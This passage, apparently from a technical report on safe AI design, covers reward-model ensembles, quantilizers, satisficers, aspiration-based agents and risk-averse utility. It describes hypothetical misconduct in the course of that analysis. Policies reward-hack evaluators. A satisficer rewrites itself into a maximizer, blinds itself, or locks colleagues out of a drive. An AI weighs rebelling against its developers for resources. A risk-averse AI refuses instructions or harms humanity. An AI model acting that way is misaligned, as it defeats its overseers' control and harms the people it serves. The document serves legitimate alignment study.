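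The influence bound holds in both cases, but in the second the sigmoid has saturated for the nine models because of where the zero point lies. A raw score of 12 has no meaning by itself, because only gaps between answers predict human choices. If the designers apply the sigmoid to the gap between each model's scores for A and B, they get both cases right. In the first case, the chance that A is better is 88% under nine models and near zero under the tenth, for an average of 79%. In the second, it is 98% under nine models and 27% under the tenth, for an average of 91%.

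The centered sigmoid does this whenever one of the two answers is the reference. If both answers are far better than the reference, it saturates again. Comparing every pair of answers directly would avoid this saturation, but with three or more answers it can produce the same cycles as normalizing each decision separately.

### Penalizing disagreement

Designers can also leave the scores unbounded and lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that three common rules are versions of a single formula:

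reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

β sets how pessimistic the rule is, and Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity. The rule gives the plain average of the models' scores when β is very large and the lowest score any model gives when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

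The next table applies these rules to the two examples. A β of 5 corresponds to subtracting 0.1 times the variance.

| Rule | First example: A, B | Choice | Second example: A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.8, 5.0 | B | 10.8, 7.3 | A |
| Average of sigmoids | 0.84, 0.55 | A | 0.950, 0.973 | B |
| Lowest score | 0, 0 | Tie | 0, 1 | B |
| Average − 0.1 × variance | 1.8, −17.5 | A | 9.5, 6.9 | A |
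| Average − 0.5 × variance | 1.6, −107.5 | A | 4.3, 5.1 | B |
| Full formula, β = 5 | 1.8, 0.5 | A | 8.5, 6.7 | A |

A mild penalty gets both examples right, but a stronger one gets the second wrong because the nine models score A so highly that the tenth model's score counts as a large disagreement.

Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance rule can also produce a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighting of the models could justify. In the first example, it gives B a reward of −17.5, although no model scored B below 0. Variance grows with the square of the outlier, so the tenth model's score counts against B once it passes about 11. A single faulty model can therefore lower an answer's reward by scoring it far too high.

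The full formula avoids this. However high the tenth model scores B, it can raise B's reward from 0 to at most 0.53. But there is no matching limit on how far a low score can reduce the reward. If the tenth model scored B at −50, the reward would be about −38. A cautious designer may want that asymmetry, even though it means one badly wrong model can stop the agent from acting.

Experiments with these penalties have given mixed results. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often training left a policy worse than the model it started from, according to a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report these probabilities at the tightest and loosest limits on how far the policy could move:

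| Training reward | Tightest limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 64% |
| Average − 0.1 × variance | 27% | 62% |
| Score divided by its variance | 7% | 5% |

The third method first subtracts a weighted average of the scores for the prompt. With only two answers, it always favours the same one as the plain average does, so it would still push the policy towards B in the first example, but only about one-fourteenth as hard as it pushes towards A in the second. It limits how strongly an uncertain score moves the policy and doesn't try to correct the ranking. On a smaller model the advantage was modest, at 25% against 38% at the loosest limit.

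In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model to output a range of plausible scores for each answer. They measured uncertainty by how much this range overlapped with the ranges for other answers, then subtracted a multiple of the overlap from the score. The overlap always lies between 0 and 1, so this penalty, unlike the variance rule, has a maximum. The policy's win rate peaked after about 600 training steps and then declined with an ordinary reward model, but it kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak with the penalty.

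The KL penalty may be unnecessary if the reward model is pessimistic enough. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A policy trained on the fine-tuned model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while a policy trained on the original model did much worse without the penalty.

### Errors the models share

The ensemble examples all depend on nine models being right when the tenth is wrong. If all ten score a bad answer at 50, the variance is zero, so no penalty applies, and every rule in the table picks that answer over one they all score at 2.

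Averaging more models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces this to 0.63. If half of the variance comes from a shared source, averaging ten models reduces it only to 1.48, and adding more can't bring it below 1.41. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. If the models are unbiased, the policy's expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√*n* as the number of models *n* grows. If they share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that is optimal under the biased reward.

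Ensemble members are likely to share errors because developers often build them all from the same base model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges trained on related data can share the errors that optimization finds, so adding judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information. Disagreement among the members is then a poor warning sign. Sun and colleagues trained five-model ensembles on data in which they had deliberately reversed some of the human preferences, and the disagreement among the five models didn't track how many preferences were reversed. Disagreement was also about the same on ordinary chat as on legal questions and on Chinese and Japanese text, which the models had not trained on.

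Using different base models makes sharing less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators from different developers, including the model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

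## Quantilizers: limiting the choice instead of the reward

Combining more reward models doesn't help when they all overrate the same bad answer. A quantilizer can limit the damage even then, because it restricts how far any reward, right or wrong, can change what the agent does. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent picks at random from the best few percent of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one.

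The set of ordinary actions is the base distribution, which gives each action a probability. The designers might base it on how often people take each action in the same situation. The agent then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected reward.
2. Go down the ranking until the base probabilities of the actions add up to a fraction *q*. If the last action would overshoot, count only part of its probability.
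3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for it.

Designers who can only sample from the base distribution can approximate this. For *q* = 0.01, they can draw 1,000 actions and choose at random among the best 10. At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it tends toward picking the best action the base distribution can produce.

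For the shared drive, the base distribution could be what careful employees do when asked to tidy up. Suppose 999 in 1,000 tidy the drive in some way and one leaves it alone. If M is a million, leaving the drive alone has an expected reward of 1,000 and ranks first. But it makes up only a tenth of the top 1%, and good ways of tidying make up the rest. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 therefore leaves the drive alone 10% of the time, and would do the same if M were a trillion.

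### Taylor's bound

Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by *q*, and every other action gets zero. So for every action,

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

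sum of Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01, at most 100 times.

If Hypothesis 1 is right, leaving the drive alone has a cost of 1 to the overseer. One employee in 1,000 does so, which makes the expected cost of acting like a randomly chosen employee 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Here it is exactly 0.1, because the costly action is at the top of the ranking.

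The proof doesn't use the reward, so the bound holds however wrong the reward is. The designers don't need to know the cost function either. The cost can be the damage itself, meaning the overseer's loss compared with the best available action, because that loss is never negative. The bound is then in the overseer's units, and the designers can get it without putting rival hypotheses on a common scale.

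### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected reward of any agent whose expected cost is guaranteed to stay within *k*/*q*. The guarantee must hold for every hidden cost that is never negative and averages at most *k* under the base distribution.

An agent that makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution can't meet that condition, because the whole cost might fall on that action. If the action's base probability is γ(*a*), its cost could be *k*/γ(*a*) and the average cost under the base distribution would still be only *k*. So the agent can give each action a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. To get the most reward within these limits, it gives the highest-reward action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer.

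So there is no limit on the harm an agent can do by taking an action people never take. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the same can happen with an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. This agent tends to settle on one action, and if the possible actions form a continuum, the base probability of any single action is zero.

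A KL penalty spreads out the agent's choices, but it limits an average over actions, not each action separately. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, answers above a threshold of 1,000 became ten million times as likely at a divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely.

Lowering *q* improves the agent's average score but raises the limit on its average hidden cost. Suppose the scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, in the overseer's units, and the hidden cost averages at most 0.001. The average score of the top fraction *q* is then 1 − *q*/2, and its average hidden cost is at most 0.001/*q*.

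| *q* | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | −0.0005 |

The best guarantee comes at about *q* = 0.045. If all ordinary actions had the same score, being selective would gain nothing, so the best choice would be *q* = 1.

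### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

Taylor assumed that costs are never negative, so an action can turn out worse than its score but not better. Carey relaxed this assumption by letting each action also carry a hidden benefit of up to *c*, which lowers the guarantee by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. For example, if *q* = 0.01, the hidden part of an action's value might average −0.001 under the base distribution. Under the quantilizer, it would then average at least −0.1 if there are no hidden benefits, but only at least −99.1 if *c* is 1.

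The drop is so large because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the average. Suppose that, while tidying, 99% of employees also do something useful worth 1, the other 1% do damage worth 99.1, and the reward counts neither. The average effect is −0.001, which looks nearly harmless. But if the damaging 1% happen to have the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 copies only those employees.

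Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, because a maximizer's losses are then limited.

Which of these cases is realistic depends on the task. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous agent's actions could have astronomically good or bad effects, so in theory only imitation would be safe. Taylor's assumption is more plausible for a narrow task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Tidying a shared drive is probably such a task, if the designers can measure how often careful employees do harm.

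### Limits on scores and limits on actions

The influence bound and Taylor's bound each cover cases that the other misses. The influence bound limits how much a hypothesis can add to an option's score, while Taylor's limits how much more likely an action can become, whatever its score.

Suppose none of the assistant's hypotheses includes the fact that the payroll program reads its data from one folder. Moving that folder would make the drive slightly tidier, so an agent that maximizes expected reward moves it, and nobody gets paid. Bounding the scores doesn't help, because no hypothesis has an extreme score. But if only one employee in 10,000 would move the folder, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 moves it at most 1% of the time.

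The same limit applies to handing the job to another AI system. MIRI notes that an agent that accepts any good-enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if such delegation has very low probability under the base distribution.

A quantilizer offers little protection against common actions. Suppose one employee in five deletes old drafts while tidying, and the quantilizer gives a credence of 0.001 to a hypothesis on which deleting drafts is worth a million. Deletions then fill the top 1%, so the quantilizer always deletes the drafts. Taylor's bound still holds, since deletion is only five times as likely as it is among employees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same hypothesis could add at most 0.001 to the expected reward for deleting, so an agent that maximized expected reward would keep the drafts if the other hypotheses favoured keeping them by more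 than that.

Designers can combine the two limits by bounding the rewards under each hypothesis, averaging them by credence, and giving the result to a quantilizer. The bound has to come before the averaging because a quantilizer, like best-of-N sampling, uses only the ranking of the final scores. In that order, the assistant reliably tidies the shared drive and keeps the drafts, and it still rarely moves the payroll folder.

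Neither limit helps much if Hypothesis 2 is true. When M is a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and unbounded scores still tidies 90% of the time, so its expected loss is 900,000, compared with a million for the bounded agent.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's safety depends on the base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges. A quantilizer can be certain to take an action whose base probability is *q* or more. If 1% of employees would accidentally wipe the drive, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might wipe it every time.

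Such rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 tries, the designers would need to watch about 30,000 tries without seeing one. Even then, *q* = 0.01 would only keep the risk under 1%. If they train a network to imitate the employees, the network may make mistakes that no employee would. And if it predicts one person very accurately, it puts almost all the probability on a single action, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

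Giving every possible action the same probability requires no data, but it also removes any reason to think the actions are safe. An action that the agent can carry out in a thousand trivially different ways would get a thousand shares of the probability. If the probabilities come from what people do, the variants split the action's original share.

Turner gives another reason to avoid a uniform base distribution. Maximizers tend to gain power under most reward functions, because a powerful agent can choose from a larger set of outcomes, which usually contains the best one. Turner proved that quantilizers with a uniform base distribution have a similar tendency, and conjectures that the result extends to any base distribution in which each outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as each outcome in the smaller one.

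A quantilizer is also unlikely to take good actions that people rarely take. MIRI's example is an AI system designed to cure cancer. The system might lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first, but a base distribution drawn from human behaviour would make that plan very unlikely. It would also make a real cure very unlikely, because no researcher has found one. If one plan in a billion in the base distribution works, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of picking a working plan. Lowering *q* enough to make a cure likely would make the guarantee useless.

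### Repeated choices

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes a risky step ten times in a row, and people take that step 10% of the time, independently. People would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If the risky step always scores highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it every time and always causes the disaster. The quantilizer makes each risky step only ten times as likely, but over ten steps this multiplies the chance of disaster by ten billion.

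The problem doesn't arise when each decision's harm is separate and the harms add up. The total is then at most 1/*q* times the base total. Stock trading, MIRI's example of a task where an agent might cause a crash, doesn't fit this assumption because a trade that is harmless alone may be dangerous as part of a long series.

Designers could instead have the agent choose a whole ten-step plan at once. With *q* = 0.1, the disastrous plan has a probability of at most one in a billion. But the agent becomes much less useful. Suppose each of ten tasks has a clever solution that one employee in ten would find. A quantilizer that chooses separately for each task finds all ten, while one that chooses among whole plans finds fewer than three on average, because even the best tenth of ordinary plans rarely contain more than three.

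Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for sequential decisions in 2018, one of several extensions listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*. The agent moves between a finite number of states and knows the odds of each move. The hidden cost is a penalty for being in certain states, and its average is at most η when a trusted reference policy is in charge. Kosoy's agent maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest visit ratio)

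The visit ratio of a state is the share of time the agent spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there, with later times counting for less. The agent can therefore depart from the reference policy at many steps, as long as it doesn't spend far more time in any state than the reference policy does. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, so the planning isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

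This handles the ten risky steps only if the state records how many the agent has taken. Otherwise the penalty depends on the agent's history, and the guarantee doesn't cover such penalties. Designers therefore have to know in advance which features of the past could matter, and each one they record multiplies the number of states.

### Carey's experiments

LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the experiments are old and small. Carey tested them in 2019 on three simple tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward:

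| Task | What the designer wanted | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish line quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey collected between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task, ranked them by the proxy reward, and trained networks to imitate the top fraction. For comparison, Carey trained other networks to imitate all the demonstrations, and trained reinforcement learning agents to maximize the proxy.

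By the designer's standard, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks but mostly failed to beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger *q* did about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Only Video Pinball met Taylor's assumption, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. The theory was therefore a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. One possible reason is that the networks only approximated a quantilizer, and imitating fewer demonstrations leaves less data to learn from.

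### Errors close to the base distribution

Best-of-N sampling is the method in current use most similar to quantilizing. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the N samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its base probability. Taylor's bound therefore applies with N in place of 1/*q*. For the same guarantee, a quantilizer gets a slightly higher average score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 100 answers averages 0.990 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages 0.995.

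Designers can't tell from the bound when to stop increasing N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise and then fall, or fall from the start. Their method for finding the best N needs a set of answers with known true rewards, which designers usually lack.

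Whether mild selection helps depends on where the errors are. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculated this exactly for a model with five possible answers:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
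| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Score A overrates two rare answers, while score B badly overrates the most common one. Wahi modelled optimization that could shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and up to a set limit. Under score B, it raised the average score to 0.870 but cut the average true reward from the base model's 0.3085 to about 0.042. Yet answer a became only 1.84 times as likely, and no other answer became more likely.

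Wahi didn't test a quantilizer, but the same figures show what one would do:

| *q* | True reward under score A | True reward under score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |

Under score A, a moderate quantilizer does very well and beats best-of-N sampling, which peaks at about 0.68. Under score B, even *q* = 0.5 removes all the true reward, because the overrated answer fills the whole top half. Taylor's bound permits this because score B overrates the base distribution's answers by 0.45 on average, so at *q* = 0.5 the overestimate can reach 0.9, which is the entire score.

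Designers could also skip the top of the ranking, where they expect the worst errors. Under score A, skipping the top 4% and sampling from the next 16% always gives answer c, for a true reward of 0.9. Under score B, the same rule always gives answer a.

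## Goals that level off: satisficing and diminishing value

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, but a satisficer doesn't need one because it accepts any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people actually choose. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops hunting for an apartment after finding one that is good enough.

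For an AI system, "good enough" could mean at least three things:

- An expected-reward satisficer accepts any option whose expected reward reaches a set level.
- A probability maximizer takes the option with the best chance of reaching that level.
- A target-range agent tries to land between a lower and an upper limit, which designers can place either on the expected reward or on the reward itself.

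The table applies these designs to the shared drive, with M at 1,000,000, a level of 0.9 and a range from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Design | Tidying | Leaving the drive alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of at least 0.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 | Either |
| Best chance of a reward of at least 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Tidies |
| Expected reward between 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.999 | 1,000 | Tidies |
| Best chance of a reward between 0.9 and 1.1 | 99.9% | 0% | Tidies |

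### A level on the expected reward

A single unlikely hypothesis can be enough to lift an option's expected reward to the threshold. Leaving the drive alone reaches an expected reward of 0.9 once M is 900, even though the assistant is 99.9% sure that the overseer wants the mess gone. The assistant might still tidy, since both options meet the threshold, but its rule does not favor tidying.

A higher level makes this worse. If the designers set it at 2, tidying falls short at 0.999, and the only option that passes depends on Hypothesis 2.

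Levels that are out of reach also make an agent restless. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. It scores each action by

(share of past choices) × (average reward so far − level)

and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it has chosen action A 80% of the time, for an average of 0.6, and action B 20% of the time, for an average of 0.5. With the level at 0.55, A scores 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With the level at 0.9, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.08, so it switches to B, which has done worse. If no action can reach the level, the agent never settles. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the level in light of the evidence reduced the agent's losses.

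Designers also have to decide how the system chooses when several options pass. It could pick among them in proportion to their probability under a base distribution. If a fifth of ordinary actions pass, no action becomes more than five times as likely as before, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2. But if only one in a million passes, the limit rises to a million times.

### Maximizing the chance of success

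Suppose an outcome scores 1 if its reward reaches the level and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is the probability of reaching the level, so a probability maximizer is an ordinary maximizer on a scale from 0 to 1, as a commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) pointed out. The influence bound applies with a width of 1, so Hypothesis 2 can change the chance of success by at most 0.001, whatever M is.

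The stakes now affect the agent's decision only through the choice of level. In the earlier file example, keeping the file scores 0, while deleting it gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1. If the level is 1, the agent deletes the file because only deleting can reach that level, but if the level is 0, it keeps the file because keeping is certain to reach it.

A probability maximizer also has no natural stopping point. After the assistant tidies the drive, its chance of success is 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is its credence in Hypothesis 2. It might be able to raise the chance to 0.9999 by rebuilding the old layout from a backup in a form that a court would accept. That would add only 0.0009, but if no other action adds more, the assistant will do it next, so Hypothesis 2 will determine this decision even though it was too unlikely to affect the first.

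Rebuilding the old layout is harmless, but locking colleagues out of the drive so they can't disrupt it again might raise the chance of success just as much.

Designers could penalize the agent for effort. Suppose each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt and carries a penalty of 0.0001. The first check gains 0.0009 and the second would gain only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent checks once and stops. The penalty also has to cover harm to other people, or the agent will still lose little by locking colleagues out.

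### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong's argument is about expected-reward satisficers that can rewrite their own code:

1. Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its level.
2. A maximizer with the same reward function would get at least as much expected reward, because it always takes the best option.
3. So the satisficer can also reach its level by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
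4. If rewriting itself is simpler than the plan, this is the easier way to pass.

A satisficer's rule doesn't discourage it from turning itself into a maximizer, because the rule ignores how far an option exceeds the required level. Armstrong concludes that we should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers ban such changes extremely carefully.

One commenter asked why a satisficer that was already going to reach its required level of expected reward would bother to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. Requiring the agent to stay above that level forever doesn't help either, because it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news ever lowered its expected reward.

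Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. Sally's target is an expected 9 paperclips, and she is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one. She wouldn't need to if she could commit before the toss to turning down the 9, but that is the maximizer's strategy.

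The most useful objection is that the cap should apply to each outcome, as it does with capped rewards in training, rather than to the average. An agent that caps the average at 9 is satisfied with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that caps each outcome at 9 would much rather make nine paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would take the gamble, so this agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer of a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

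An upper limit gives an agent a stronger reason not to become a maximizer. If the agent scores 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, becoming a maximizer would push the expected number above 11 and reduce its score to 0.

Apart from cases like Sally's, Armstrong's argument shows only that nothing stops a satisficer from becoming a maximizer, not that it has a motive to. Whether it would become one depends on how it searches for options and breaks ties. Even an agent whose cap is set correctly could delegate the work to a maximizer, a risk MIRI noted, and the maximizer might keep working after the agent was satisfied.

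### Steering into a range

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* presents SatisfIA, a research project on agents that meet constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximizing. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the project's simplest algorithm, which provably makes the expected value of one variable equal a target if the target is feasible.

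*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent whose goal covers several quantities at once. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The acceptable totals of apples, oranges and euros form a convex set, so any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, because the set already defines which trade-offs are acceptable.

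Suppose the assistant has a target for just one quantity: it should free up an expected 6 gigabytes on the shared drive. There is an even chance that the drive contains an old video archive. With the archive, the assistant could free anything from 0 to 20 gigabytes, and without it, from 0 to 10. Before looking, it can therefore achieve any expected total from 0 to 15, and 6 is 40% of the way up that range. It keeps to 40% after it looks, aiming for 8 gigabytes if it finds the archive and 4 if it doesn't, which averages to 6. With more quantities, the algorithm works out the agent's position relative to several reference policies in a similar way.

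Dima and colleagues proved that, given suitable reference policies, the agent's expected totals fall in the acceptable set whenever some policy can achieve this. The proof assumes that the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent can never return to a state it has left. Usually many actions would meet the aspiration, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how conservative they are. Dima and colleagues suggest several such safety criteria, but these are heuristics, and the proof doesn't show that they make the agent safe.

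The guarantee covers only the average, and the assistant in the example never frees exactly 6 gigabytes. This limitation matters more when an unlikely hypothesis has huge stakes. Suppose the expected reward for the shared drive must be between 0.9 and 1.1, M is 1,000,000, and scrambling all the file names is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The assistant could scramble the names 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise leave the drive alone. Its expected reward would be 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is within the range. The upper limit stops the assistant from pursuing the full 1,000, but the assistant can still get all the reward it needs from Hypothesis 2.

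Designers could instead treat the reward on each hypothesis as a separate quantity with its own range. This would avoid putting the hypotheses on one scale, but the agent would ignore its credences, so a one-in-a-million hypothesis would impose as strict a requirement as the obvious one. If the designers demanded 90% of the best possible result on each hypothesis, no policy for the shared drive would qualify.

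### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing while a language model writes, without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. At each step, it estimates how each candidate next token would affect the final scores, then raises the probability of the better candidates. It gives harmlessness extra weight only when the answer would otherwise fall short of the threshold.

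To check that a threshold makes sense, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. A reward model scored the answers' harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless. With a harmlessness threshold, SITAlign beat the best earlier method for combining several rewards by 22.3% in helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good.

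SITAlign limits only some goals. It still maximizes helpfulness, so any flaw in the helpfulness score can still be exploited. The threshold also applies to an expected score, so a set of answers can meet it even if some are very bad. If half the answers score −2 and half score −22, the average meets a threshold of −12.

### Diminishing returns to resources

A threshold treats a near miss as a complete failure and ignores everything above it. A smooth curve avoids both problems. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose one in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), where they argue that developers should train AI systems to place diminishing value on money, computing power and other resources. They recommend the function

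u(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*kx*)

where *x* is the agent's wealth in dollars and *k* sets how fast the curve levels off. Having nothing scores 0, and no fortune scores more than 1.

With *k* = 0.01, the agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing:

- The sure $40 scores 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330.
- The gamble scores 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.316.

An even chance of $100 is worth $50 on average, but this agent values it the same as a sure $38, so it would take a sure $40 instead. At a tenth of the stakes it prefers the gamble, because an even chance of $10 scores 0.048 and a sure $4 scores 0.039.

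The proposal is a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining it vast resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it valued resources linearly, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With *k* = 0.01, the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperating, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is slightly more than 0.5. Thornley and MacAskill convert this into a wage of about 10 cents a day.

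A much larger *k* would cause a different problem. With *k* = 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. A much smaller *k* raises the price of cooperation, which is about $3.94 million when *k* is one in a million.

No payment works if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this rules out deals with extremely powerful systems and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker ones.

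### Why this curve

On the scale *v*/(*v* + 1), a profitable year for the office could change the assistant's choices by pushing every score towards the ceiling. The curve 1 − e^(−*kx*) doesn't have that problem. If the agent already has *c* dollars, its score after gaining *x* more is 1 − e^(−*kc*) × e^(−*kx*). The factor e^(−*kc*) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion.

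The agent also has no reason to rewrite itself in the way Armstrong feared. It already maximizes an expected score, and a successor that valued money linearly would take gambles that the agent rates as bad. Repeating the gambles doesn't change this, because the agent rejects a series of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone. It rejects a gamble when the average of e^(−*kx*) over its outcomes is more than 1. For independent gambles these averages multiply, so if each is more than 1, the product is too.

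The curve has a ceiling but no floor. A debt of $500 scores about −147, so a 1% chance of it outweighs any possible gain for an agent that starts with nothing. A rule that wealth can't fall below zero wouldn't fix this for a rich agent. At $70,000, the agent's score is within 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the ceiling, so it would turn down any amount of money to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. Someone could therefore control this agent with an unlikely threat, even though the ceiling prevents them from doing so with an unlikely promise.

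Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the risk of a hellish future, even if following it would almost certainly do great good. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare, and prefer to combine it with following instructions within limits.

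### Training on small gambles

Developers can safely offer an AI small prizes during training but not a real chance to take over the world, so the proposal depends on whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained models on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. In the test, a "Cooperate" option offered a higher chance of a modest amount, and a "Rebel" option offered a lower chance of an astronomical amount.

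These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | What it does | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
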